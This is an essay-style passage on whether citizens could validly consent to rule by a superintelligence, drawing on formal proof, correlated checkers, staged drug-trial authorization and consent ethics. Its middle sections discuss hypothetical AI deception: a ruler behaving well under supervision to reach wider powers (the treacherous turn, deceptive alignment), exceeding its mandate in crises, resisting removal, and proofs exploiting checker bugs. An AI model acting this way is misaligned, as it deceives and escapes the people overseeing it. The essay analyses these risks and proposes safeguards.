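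People still have to read the statement, which can be surprisingly difficult. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It claims that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. This version is false, although it looks right, since Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of it, so a slip is more dangerous when it produces a statement that is true but weaker than the one people wanted.

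Xena found that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. Other statements are too long to take in. An AI system has proved the classification of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the definitions behind that statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

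The terms of a government may be hard to state this exactly. A programmer might write a promise that income tax will never exceed 40% as "tax divided by income is at most 0.4". In Lean, any number divided by zero is zero, so this rule would allow a tax of a million pounds on someone who earned nothing. Writing "tax is at most 0.4 times income" fixes the problem, but someone still has to define income, and real tax codes spend many pages on whether it includes gifts, pensions and free housing.

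Such a proof would also cover only the ruler's software. It could show that the system never issued an order setting the tax too high, but not that officials carried out its orders correctly or that the ruler had not introduced a compulsory "fee" instead. Proving that no policy would cause a famine would require a mathematical model of farming, trade and weather, and errors in the model could make the conclusion wrong.

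De Moura describes a general-purpose AI that converted a file-compression library into Lean and proved it correct for every possible input. But few political goals are as clear as the goal of compression, which is that unpacking a file should give back the original. Formal proof could be very useful for a few narrow terms, such as a guarantee that no command from the ruler can switch off the part of its software that obeys a removal order. Nobody knows how to write "treat people fairly" or "do not manipulate anyone" as a statement that Lean could check.

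### Three checkers with the same blind spot

No single method is reliable enough, so an obvious solution is to use several. Suppose three checkers examine the terms of rule, and each misses a bad term 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same bad term 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a flaw they all share, which hides 5% of bad terms from all three. Each checker also independently misses about 5.3% of the remaining bad terms, which brings its total back to 10%, but all three rarely miss the same one this way. Together they miss about 5.01% of bad terms, roughly fifty times as many as before.

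| Number of checkers | All miss a bad term if independent | All miss it if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

In the last column, adding seven more checkers barely reduces the risk. If two checkers have already missed a bad term, the third will miss it about 95% of the time, so its approval adds almost as little evidence as a follower's agreement with a guru. Three signatures would look much more reassuring to voters than one, but in this case they would only halve the risk.

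AI checkers trained on the same data or with the same methods could share a flaw. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. Using different models helped more. In seven-member panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

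Because human checkers share the limits of human thought, adding more of them, whether a second commission or a million voters, will not catch a danger that is beyond human comprehension. Using both people and several unrelated AI systems would therefore be safer than using more of either alone.

Even checkers with different flaws can fail together if something exploits a flaw in each. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, which he had produced with the help of AI. According to skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes an account of the incident, the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's proof-checking kernel, which the developers fixed an hour after it was reported. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a separate checker, nanoda, did not have the same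 bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. In September, Lean's developers announced that they had fixed three more such problems, found by using AI to attack the kernel (Lean, 2026).

Something similar could happen to the terms of rule without anyone intending it. If the checkers rejected a draft, its drafters would revise it and try again. Suppose they submitted twenty bad drafts, each with a separate chance of passing. The chance that at least one passed would be about 2% with three independent checkers and about 64% with checkers that shared the flaw.

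Organizers could look for flaws that all the checkers share by secretly planting bad terms among the real ones and counting how many get past every checker. They should do this and publish the results before the vote. But people can plant only terms they already recognize as bad, so the test would not reveal whether the checkers miss dangers no human has thought of.

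## Whether authority can be granted in stages

Under staged authorization, people would grant a superintelligent ruler a little authority, see how it used that authority, and then decide whether to grant more. Drug trials work in a similar way. Researchers cannot check a new drug for dangers that no one has thought of, so they give a little of it to a few volunteers and recruit more only if the first ones come to no serious harm.

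### How medicine takes small steps

In phase 1 of testing, a few dozen people take the drug, usually starting with a very low dose, while doctors look for harm. In phase 2, perhaps a few hundred patients take it, and researchers start to find out whether it works. Phase 3 compares the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo and may involve thousands of patients. Someone who joins phase 1 consents only to phase 1. Those who join later can learn what happened to earlier volunteers, so their consent forms describe risks nobody knew about at the start.

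Researchers usually raise the dose in steps. A common rule for cancer drugs is to give a dose to three patients, and to go higher if none of them has a severe reaction. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if all three of those are fine. If a dose severely harms a share *p* of patients, the chance that the researchers will move on to a higher one is

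(1 − *p*)^3 + 3*p*(1 − *p*)^2 × (1 − *p*)^3.

The rule would miss a dose that harms 30% of patients about 49% of the time. It still protects people, because the next dose is only slightly higher and only a few more patients will take it before the doctors get another chance to notice the harm.

Researchers also decide in advance which results would make them stop the trial, since people who have spent ten years working on a drug can find ways to explain away bad results. If they discover a new side effect during the trial, they have to tell the participants and may have to ask for their consent again. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, however many times they have already consented.

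This right to withdraw makes ignorance much easier to accept. A woman who doesn't know how a drug will make her feel can try it, find out, and change her mind. The right protects her less well against harm that arrives all at once or continues after she withdraws.

Biobanks also ask for consent to uses that donors can't foresee. Someone who gives blood for heart research in 2026 can't know that a company will want to use it in 2034 to study the genetics of intelligence. Many biobanks ask donors once to permit a wide range of future research. Under dynamic consent, the biobank keeps in touch with donors, usually through a website, and tells them about new uses as they arise. Donors can accept some and refuse others, so this donor could decide about the intelligence study once it was proposed.

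Donors may get tired of these requests and stop opening them, and then the biobank has to decide whether silence counts as consent. If it does, the donors who have stopped reading are no better off than if they had signed once. With a ruler, it would be safer to treat silence as refusal, so that its authority ended unless people voted to renew it. Donors can also accept or refuse a study individually, but voters would mostly have to accept or refuse a stage of government together.

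### A first dose that was too large

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy young men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at Northwick Park Hospital in London. TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated the immune system's T cells, and its makers hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Six of the men received the drug and two a placebo. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). The researchers started the men on 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller.

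The doctors began a new infusion about every ten minutes. Senn, in *Ethical and Practical Issues in Phase 1 Trials in Healthy Volunteers*, uses the trial to argue that nobody can plan such a study without calculation, and a very simple one would have helped here. The first man complained of a headache after about 50 minutes. At one infusion every ten minutes, the next four men would have had theirs by then. According to Attarwala, the first volunteer was already ill when the doctors gave the drug to the sixth.

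All six men who had received the drug developed a violent inflammatory reaction. Their organs began to fail, and they went into intensive care. They survived, but *Living in LALA land*, a later review of antibody drugs, mentions permanent injury to some of them, and one man lost fingers and toes.

The dose had looked tiny because the researchers compared it with what monkeys could tolerate. Scientists later found that one type of T cell carries the drug's target in humans but not in those monkeys, so the monkeys could not have reacted as the men did. Others estimated that the men's dose was enough to occupy about 90% of the targets in the body, so by that measure the supposedly small first step was close to the largest possible.

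The British government asked a panel under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to recommend changes. The panel made 22 recommendations, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* describes one, which was to give the first dose of such a drug to one person and wait long enough for any reaction to appear before treating anyone else. The panel also wanted outside experts to advise on riskier drugs and researchers to take a broader approach to calculating doses, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. The European Medicines Agency published new guidelines in 2007. It revised them after a volunteer died in another early trial, at Rennes in 2016, as *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts.

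People could misjudge the size of a first political step in a similar way. If every minister consulted a superintelligence each morning, and it was more persuasive than any human adviser, it might already have most of the influence it would ever have, even though its only role was to give advice. A precaution based on the panel's rule about the first dose would be to let one town or one ministry consult the machine for a year before anyone else does.

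### A schedule for a ruler

A country that wanted to proceed in stages might use a schedule like this one:

| Stage | What the ruler may do | What people could learn | Test for moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Publish recommendations, which officials may ignore | Whether its forecasts come true, and whether its explanations help anyone predict its next recommendation | Following its advice worked better than ignoring it, in cases that outsiders could judge | Stop asking |
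| 2. Narrow, reversible decisions | Set bus timetables and hospital waiting lists in a few towns | How it treats people when its decisions bind them, and whether it obeys when they overrule it | Errors stayed below a published limit, and every attempt to overrule it worked | Staff take over again within days |
| 3. Wider decisions for a fixed term | Run whole services and set taxes within limits | Who gains and who loses, and what it is like to live under its decisions | Some towns took their powers back and managed without it | Its authority ends after four years unless voters renew it |
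| 4. General rule | Make binding decisions on nearly everything | How it behaves when nobody can easily stop it | No later stage | Probably only with the ruler's cooperation |

Each stage would need its own vote, since agreeing to let a superintelligence arrange bus services does not mean agreeing to let it write criminal law. Before each stage begins, the organizers should publish the tests the superintelligence must pass, and somebody other than the superintelligence should decide whether it has passed.

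The middle stages would supply the past cases that the first leaflet would lack, a gap that seemed permanent in the opening example. Nobody can run a randomized trial of world government, but a country could choose at random which towns the machine would serve and compare them with the rest. If the machine had managed the water supply in a neighbouring country for four years, a farmer who wondered what "disruption" meant could ask the farmers there.

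A person who grants authority to a superintelligence in stages might still be unable to follow its reasoning. If that reasoning is incomprehensible, later stages won't make it any easier to understand. But she could learn what the superintelligence does, how it responds when people object, and which of her rights it affects. On Millum and Bromwich's theory, knowing which of her rights are affected matters most for valid consent, and staging would improve that knowledge a good deal.

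A country could also decide to stay at the third stage permanently. This would roughly match Rost's bounded authority, the arrangement behind the six tests, in which the machine has authority over a single domain and human institutions can override it and must regularly reauthorize it. Rost excludes world government and the replacement of democracy, but doubts that a country could keep to these limits once the machine was working well.

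### What 300 good decisions would prove

Suppose the ruler makes 300 decisions at one stage and none causes a disaster. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance of this record is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians conventionally treat a failure rate as plausible unless it would make the record less than 5% likely, so 300 decisions without a disaster are still just compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, the next 300 decisions would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster.

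Under the rule of three, failure rates of up to about 3/*n* remain plausible after *n* independent trials without a failure, because the chance of seeing no failures at a rate of *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Voters who had other good reasons to trust the ruler could reasonably expect a much lower rate. But to show from the record alone that fewer than one decision in a million was disastrous, they would need about three million decisions without a disaster.

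A superintelligence could make three million decisions about waiting lists in an afternoon. These decisions would not be independent, because a flaw in its reasoning might affect all of them or none of them. People would also learn very little from them about how it would handle a war.

The rule also assumes that any harm has had time to appear. In a pilot study of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and doctors at first found no sign of liver damage. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly became severely ill, and the researchers stopped the drug for all patients. Attarwala reports that seven others still developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only with liver transplants.

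By the rule of three, the pilot study of 43 patients could not rule out a risk of up to about 7%. A larger study might not have helped, since 4,000 patients who took the drug for four weeks could have looked just as healthy. The researchers needed more time as well as more people. Some government decisions take far longer than thirteen weeks to cause harm. A ruler could reform the schools and pass every test at the end of a four-year stage, and people might only discover that something had gone badly wrong when the pupils were thirty.

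People can learn most about later stages from early ones when the decisions are of the same kind, enough time has passed, and only the scale changes. A ruler that has managed water well in five counties will probably manage it well in fifty. Its record with water is weaker evidence of how it would run prisons, and weaker still of whether it would accept dismissal.

### Good behaviour under supervision

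Unlike a drug in clinical trials, a superintelligence could hide its dangers in the early stages in order to reach the later ones. In his 2014 book, Bostrom described an AI that cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise stop it, and pursues its own aims once they no longer can. He called this the treacherous turn. Rost mentions a related idea from AI safety research, "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to have the right goals during evaluation but pursues different ones once deployed.

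The ruler we are considering means well, so it would not turn on people in this way. But voters can't see its motives, and they might learn surprisingly little about them from the stages. Suppose they believe there is a 90% chance that it means well, and that a treacherous machine would behave perfectly until the final stage. After ten years of perfect behaviour, they should still put the chance at 90%, because either kind of machine would have behaved the same way. If a treacherous machine had a 50% chance of giving itself away during those ten years, a clean record would raise the figure only to about 95% (0.9 divided by 0.95).

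Even a well-meaning ruler might behave differently once supervision ended. Suppose it believed that banning alcohol would save many lives, but expected voters to dismiss it if it tried. It might say nothing about alcohol for three stages to reach the fourth, where it could do more good. Although it had no hostile plan, its restraint would mislead the people who authorized it about what it would do later.

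The organizers could test for this by giving the machine what appeared to be real power in situations they secretly controlled. They could also ask it, under the disclosure rules, which policies it would adopt if nobody could overrule it, and a well-meaning ruler might help greatly by answering honestly. They could use interpretability tools to look for plans it had not mentioned. But a superintelligence might recognize a test designed by humans, and its good behaviour would then show only how it acts under supervision.

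### Whether people could still refuse

A patient who has taken high doses of steroids for months can't safely stop suddenly. Her adrenal glands now make less of a hormone she needs to live, so her doctor has to lower the dose slowly while the glands recover. She has the same right to refuse the next pill as she had to refuse the first, but refusing has become dangerous.

A successful ruler could have the same effect on a country. After ten years of machine-run hospitals, the people who used to plan the operating lists might have retired without training anyone to replace them. This loss of skill may begin before any formal grant of authority. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the leaders of major organizations, including presidents, to become unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. If he is right, reversing the first stage would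 already be harder than just ceasing to consult the AI.

This is the main reason Rost doubts that bounded authority would stay bounded. A constitutional power to override the ruler is insufficient if the people who hold it no longer have the practical ability to use it. Rost expects the system's routine work to displace lower governments gradually, as its better results become obvious in one area after another, and describes three routes by which its powers could grow:

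- Legislatures see how well it performs and hand it more powers, each time by a proper democratic vote.
- In a pandemic, a war or a financial collapse, it acts beyond its mandate, and because this works, people approve it afterwards.
- Its domain has no clear edge, so a system that manages water finds good reasons to manage farming, and then food prices.

Rost suggests a different defence against each of the three pressures: rigid constitutional limits, crisis plans that people agree on in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries. But all three pressures would operate at once, and the ruler would often be right that a wider mandate would produce better results.

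The first route is the most troubling for a theory of consent because no one ever exceeds their authority. People might understand and validly approve each of twenty extensions without ever considering what the twenty would amount to together. One remedy would be for people to vote on the whole arrangement at each renewal, with a description of everything the ruler now controlled, not just the latest addition.

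A country could also practise taking powers back from the machine. The schedule's third test requires some towns to do this and manage without the machine before anyone moves to the fourth stage. The country could rehearse with one service each year, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. This would be expensive, and some patients might die in a month when people ran the operating lists less well than the machine. But if the country found a rehearsal too expensive or too dangerous, it would have reason to doubt that it could still refuse the machine's rule.

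The ruler would also have to let people refuse. Rost points out that a correctable superintelligence accepts limits it could overcome, and that nobody has shown how to guarantee this. A sufficiently capable system might choose to accept correction because it understood that good government depends on people's trust. A well-meaning ruler seems more likely than most to reason this way, although it might reason differently if it expected a million people to die if it were removed.

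### Steps with no way back

Some medical treatments can't be withdrawn. The wires of an old pacemaker may be so embedded in scar tissue that removing them is riskier than leaving them in. A gene therapy may change a patient's cells for the rest of her life, even if she leaves the trial the next day. Fialuridine was partly similar, because it accumulated in the DNA of patients' livers, which may be why people kept falling ill after they stopped taking it.

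People can validly consent to such treatments. But they can't rely on trying the treatment and changing their minds, so doctors have to explain more beforehand, and patients have to understand enough at that point to consent to everything that follows.

A government could take such a step by giving the ruler control of the country's weapons, letting it design its own successor without human approval, or abolishing the last institution that could replace it. A programme that changed human bodies or minds in ways that children would inherit might be irreversible even if the ruler were easy to remove.

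Earlier stages would leave people much better informed about such a step than they were at the start. What they would most need to know, though, is how the ruler behaves when nobody can stop it, and every earlier stage would have been one in which somebody could. The final grant would therefore have to meet nearly the same standard of understanding as a single vote on the whole arrangement. Staging would postpone that decision and improve the evidence for it, but could not divide it into smaller decisions. (It is a further question whether people may give up the right to withdraw at all.)

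People might also not notice when a decision becomes hard to reverse. For example, the last engineer who could run the electricity grid by hand might retire, and voters would not find this on the ballot paper. A careful schedule would require somebody to look for changes like this and to report, before each vote, which decisions people could still reverse, how long that would take and what it would cost.

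### Current proposals to limit capability

AI companies have recently begun to discuss their own staged approach. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

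Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on their post, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh on a first proposal, but a threshold can't stop anyone until it has a specific value and someone to judge whether it has been crossed.

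They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. Companies can measure either one after the first part of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The second part, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.

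OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure the week before Altman and Brockman's post. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied to him on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes the drawbacks.

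A limit on loss would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat at almost no cost by changing their training to raise the loss without making the model less able. And limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Alongside loss, he would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

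His first objection describes the same mistake researchers made in the TGN1412 trial, where they took a step that was small in milligrams but huge in its effect on T cells. Similarly, a company could make a change that lowers its model's loss only slightly but greatly increases what the model can do.

Neither company is proposing to stage authority. Their limits would govern how capable a system may become, whereas the schedule above governs what it may decide. Capability doesn't determine authority, since a parliament could let even a mediocre model run a country. Altman would apparently refuse the last stage. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their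 reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

The two kinds of staging could still support each other. If a ruler were only slightly more capable than the systems people already understood, people would have a better chance of checking its work and of catching it if it behaved well only under supervision. Raising its capability and its authority in the same step would be unwise, because if something went wrong, nobody could easily tell which change was responsible. A software update between the second and third stages could raise both together. The safest response would be to treat the updated ruler like a new drug and send it back to the first stage.

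## Whether people can knowingly agree to what they do not understand

Suppose a voter has had every kind of help. She has read the leaflet, several checkers have approved the terms, and she has lived for eight years in a town where the machine runs the water supply and the hospitals. She votes yes, knowing that she still can't follow the machine's reasoning and has no idea what it will do thirty years from now.

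People often agree to things they do not fully understand. They marry, emigrate and have children without knowing what their lives will be like afterwards, and hardly anyone calls their consent invalid. Some philosophers think that people can partly make up for their ignorance by being aware of it.

### Wrong beliefs and open questions

Anna and Beth are each offered a new drug that may affect fertility, though nobody has studied whether it does. Anna assumes it doesn't, while Beth has thought about the question and realizes she doesn't know. Beth knows no more about the drug than Anna does, but she can allow for her ignorance, which Anna can't do because she is unaware of her own. Beth might store some eggs first, choose an older drug, or decide she wants the treatment enough to take the chance.

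The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Arnon Keren and Ori Lev's (2022) view that a patient's consent can be valid if she knows that she understands little and withholds judgement accordingly. They think false beliefs undermine consent more than ignorance does, so doctors should disclose facts mainly to prevent false beliefs. By the same reasoning, a voter would not need to know whether the ruler will close her local hospital, but her consent would be doubtful if she wrongly believed that it never would.

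Most voters would probably be more like Anna than Beth. Most readers in the stroke-drug experiment felt well informed, even when they had missed the main risk. Organizers who wanted voters to recognize what they didn't know would have to teach them and then test them. They could ask whether the ruler will raise the retirement age within twenty years, and offer "yes", "no" and "nobody knows" as answers. A voter who confidently chose "no" would need more explanation.

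A harder problem is that people can leave a question open only if they can think of it. In 1700, nobody could withhold judgement about whether X-rays were safe, because nobody knew of X-rays. A voter can say that there must be dangers she cannot conceive of, but she is only acknowledging that her understanding is limited. If that were enough, a doctor could get valid consent from any patient by telling her only that people are fallible. If the ruler gave a more specific warning, such as that it knew of a risk it could not explain, voters would at least have a definite question to leave open.

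### Dracula's offer

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that for some choices, it is not enough to know exactly what you do not know. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul imagines that Dracula arrives at midnight and offers to make you a vampire. You have toured castles in Romania and interviewed his followers, who all recommend becoming one. A friend who has already accepted tells you that you can't understand the value of being a vampire until you become one.

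Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it. Someone who has never seen colour can't learn from a description what a blue sky looks like. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what you most care about. Becoming a vampire would be both, and Paul thinks that having a first child, joining the military or moving to a very different country can be too.

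The usual advice for a difficult choice is to estimate how good each outcome would be, multiply by its probability, and add up the results. Paul's examples cause trouble for this method in two places. You can't estimate how good a vampire's life would be for you, because you don't know what it is like. And even if you could, you would have to decide whose values to use. Some invented scores show the difficulty:

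| | Life as a human | Life as a vampire |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by your present values | 60 | −50 |
| Scored by the values you would have as a vampire | 10 | 90 |

Nothing in this table is uncertain, yet it recommends opposite choices. Whichever life you choose, you will probably be glad of it.

The vampires' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter. Paul wonders whether Dracula's kiss "twists their psychological desires". In another version of the story, in *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that all your friends and relatives have already become vampires and think it is wonderful. All the testimony you could get from them would then come from people who had already changed.

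Living under a superintelligence might be transformative in both of Paul's senses. People could easily imagine the result if it only made the buses more punctual, but it might also end most work, extend lives by centuries, or settle disputes so well that people lost interest in politics. Someone who has spent her life organizing a trade union can't easily tell what she would care about in such a world.

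### Why psychedelic therapy became the test case

Paul's problem has recently become a practical one for psychiatrists. Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, can cause experiences that people find impossible to describe, and some patients report that a single session changed their values. If that is right, doctors have to obtain informed consent for a change rather like the one in Paul's example of becoming a vampire.

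The question is now fairly urgent. Kuntz (2026), in *NDA Submission Complete*, reported on 9 November that the company Compass Pathways had finished applying to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval of psilocybin as a treatment for depression that has resisted other treatments. It is competing with another developer, Usona, to win the first approval of a psychedelic, according to Parrish (2026), in *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*

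In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) makes the strongest case that informed consent to this treatment is impossible. He cites a pooled analysis of early psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants reported that their values had changed for the better and 5% that they had changed for the worse. He also describes a trial for people who had smoked for decades and had tried to quit about seven times. Many of those who finally quit later called quitting one of the least important effects of the study.

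Jacobs thinks informed consent has two purposes. It stops doctors from doing things to patients without permission, and it helps patients choose what suits their values. A patient who has heard careful warnings, and perhaps talked to former patients, can give permission. But Jacobs argues that the patient can't judge whether the treatment suits her values, because she doesn't know what it is like or which values she will have afterwards. In his view, the success of earlier patients doesn't solve this, since even "a 0% regret rate among vampires" would leave you to decide whether you want to become one.

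Villiger (2024) answers that a patient can base her choice on the life she already has. Someone with severe depression knows a great deal about it and wants it to end, though she may know little about psilocybin. A change in her outlook is part of what she wants. If trials show that the treatment often helps and rarely does lasting harm, she can sensibly choose it without being able to imagine the session.

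The argument is much weaker for people who like their lives. Paul's 2014 book describes a saxophonist, blind from birth, who has built his career and his understanding of the world around sound and touch. Surgery that gave him sight might improve his life or destroy what he values most in it, and he has no misery to escape. Most people in a tolerably governed country are more like him. Villiger also relies on results from other patients. For a ruler, the nearest equivalent would be the record from earlier stages, which couldn't include general rule by the machine.

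Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024), in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, reject the problem more directly. They point out that nobody knows exactly what it is like to lose a leg or have an electrode implanted in the brain until it happens, yet patients validly agree to both. They think transformation is a matter of degree, because every experience teaches something new and any experience might change a person's values. They also think a person with no decisive reason either way can simply pick an option. Her choice would be neither fully rational nor irrational, and it would still be hers.

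Their best point is that a patient can use her present values to judge the prospect of having different ones, rather than setting them aside and guessing at her future values. For example, a man who doesn't care about his health may wish that he did, and take up running in the hope of coming to care about it. One of the three authors has no interest in ever taking a psychedelic, because they like their current values and don't want to risk changing them.

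This is a good answer to the table about vampires, which left out what you now think about becoming a creature with a vampire's values. But it works only if you know roughly how your values will change. A voter who knows only that a ruler may change her values somehow has much less to judge than the man who takes up running, who has chosen the direction in which his values will change.

The changes may also be less dramatic than patients say. For *A Transformative Trip?*, Beit, Blevins and Evans interviewed 26 people who had been to psychedelic retreats, and 25 reported some change in their identity, values, desires or behaviour. But Caporuscio (2026), in *The trip is not the transformation*, mentions a study in which people at ayahuasca retreats described changes that their friends and families did not see. Caporuscio thinks a session is more like an epiphany. It shows a person a new way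 of living, which she then has to adopt through hundreds of ordinary decisions "made with a clear head". On this view, the person who signs the consent form also decides whether to change.

Caporuscio's reply is harder to apply to government because it depends on the patient having a life outside the treatment. A psychiatrist normally lets the patient go home afterwards and make those decisions for herself, but a ruler would still be setting her taxes, running her children's schools and deciding what gets built on her street.

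### What a tissue donor signs

Biobanks have a more routine way to get permission for unknown acts. Under specific consent, a donor agrees to one study that researchers have described to her. Under broad consent, she agrees in advance to many future studies within stated limits. Under blanket consent, she agrees to any future use of her sample.

Since 2018, American federal rules have expressly allowed broad consent, but only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable private information and biological samples (Code of Federal Regulations, *General requirements for informed consent*, 2019). Researchers can't use it to enrol someone in an unspecified drug trial. The consent form must describe the kinds of research that may follow and warn the donor that she may not hear about particular studies, including some she might have refused. The law therefore requires something like Beth's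 awareness of what she didn't know, which Anna lacked.

A review board must then confirm that the donor gave broad consent, that the new study falls within its scope, and that privacy is adequately protected, as the Congressional Research Service (2017) explained. If someone declines to give broad consent, the board can't later waive the need for her consent to the same uses, according to Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule*. Researchers also have to keep track of who agreed to what, which is one reason the University of Oregon does not plan to adopt the system, according to its *Broad Consent*.

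Critics object that broad consent is not informed, because a donor can't know the purpose or risks of a study that nobody has designed yet. Defenders can reply that she is deciding whether to let a particular institution use her sample under particular rules, rather than whether to join each study, and she can understand those rules. Even specific consent leaves details open, since surgeons don't describe every step of an operation. The research also requires no further procedures on the donor's body, and the worst likely harm is a loss of privacy.

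Permission to rule could take any of the three forms:

| Form of consent | What a tissue donor might permit | What a voter might permit |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | A named study of heart disease | A named act, such as moving the capital |
| Broad | Future medical research of described kinds, with a board checking each study's scope | Decisions within a charter, with a court checking that each one fits |
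| Blanket | Anything anyone wants to do with the sample | "Anything it judges best" |

If people had to consent to each act, the superintelligence would be an adviser rather than a ruler. Blanket consent, as in the ballot measure, would cover extreme cases that most people would probably reject. Broad consent is therefore the natural model for anyone who wants a superintelligence to govern with people's permission.

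Broad consent to medical research is a poor model for consent to rule by a superintelligence in some important ways. American regulators allow broad consent where the donor has little to lose, but a citizen might lose nearly everything. A review board can also understand a proposed study well enough to say whether it counts as medical research. A court could tell whether a new tax exceeded a published limit, but it might not be able to tell whether a plan it couldn't understand counted as "education". A charter for such a ruler would therefore need limits that ordinary judges could apply without the ruler's help.

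### "You decide, doctor"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions patients who would rather leave the decision to their doctors or a village elder than hear about their options, and others who ask the doctor to lie if the news is terrible. If informed consent is a right and not a duty, it seems that a competent adult should be able to waive it. By the same reasoning, a tired electorate could tell a superintelligence to govern without explaining its decisions.

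Bioethicists are wary of letting patients give doctors unlimited authority to decide for them. They are more comfortable with what the encyclopedia calls "waiveable waivers", in which a patient asks the doctor to decide for her unless she says otherwise. She can take back control at any time, and even if she never does, the doctor has to practise knowing that she could.

People can't waive every right. They can't validly give up the right not to be enslaved, and the encyclopedia suggests that the same may be true of the right not to join a clinical trial that they can never leave. It also notes that philosophers still lack a theory of which rights people can waive.

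John Stuart Mill gave the most famous argument for such a limit in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill generally wanted society to let adults make their own mistakes, even terrible ones, but he thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. He argued that we respect the man's choice because we value his freedom, and this choice would end his freedom for good, so the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

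Ignorance strengthens the argument against permanently giving up the right to leave. Someone who could foresee every day of her life under a master, and still wanted it, would lose little by giving up that right. Nobody can foresee that much, and people could foresee even less under a superintelligence. A voter who admitted she didn't understand what she was accepting, but agreed never to reconsider, would be unable to withdraw her consent if it turned out to be a mistake.

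Pettit's objection to domination also applies, since a slave who agreed to his master's control is still under it. Permanent rule would raise a further problem because voters would be binding their grandchildren, who had no say. The man in Mill's case who sells himself into slavery gives up only his own freedom.

On the other hand, permanent rule need not be much like slavery. An owner uses a slave for his own ends, whereas a benevolent ruler might leave people free to choose their work, their religion and whom they marry. They might have far more freedom in daily life than they do now. Mill's argument is about a man who gives up all his future choices, but people under such a ruler would keep nearly all of theirs.

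People also make irreversible choices that few people want to forbid, such as donating a kidney, having children or being sterilized. Some deliberately limit their own future choices. Ulysses told his sailors to bind him to the mast and ignore his orders, because he knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards the rocks. A voter could similarly fear that a charming demagogue would one day persuade her country to dismiss a good ruler. If the law refuses to let her guard against this permanently, it overrides her considered judgement for the sake of her autonomy, which a defender of autonomy may find hard to justify.

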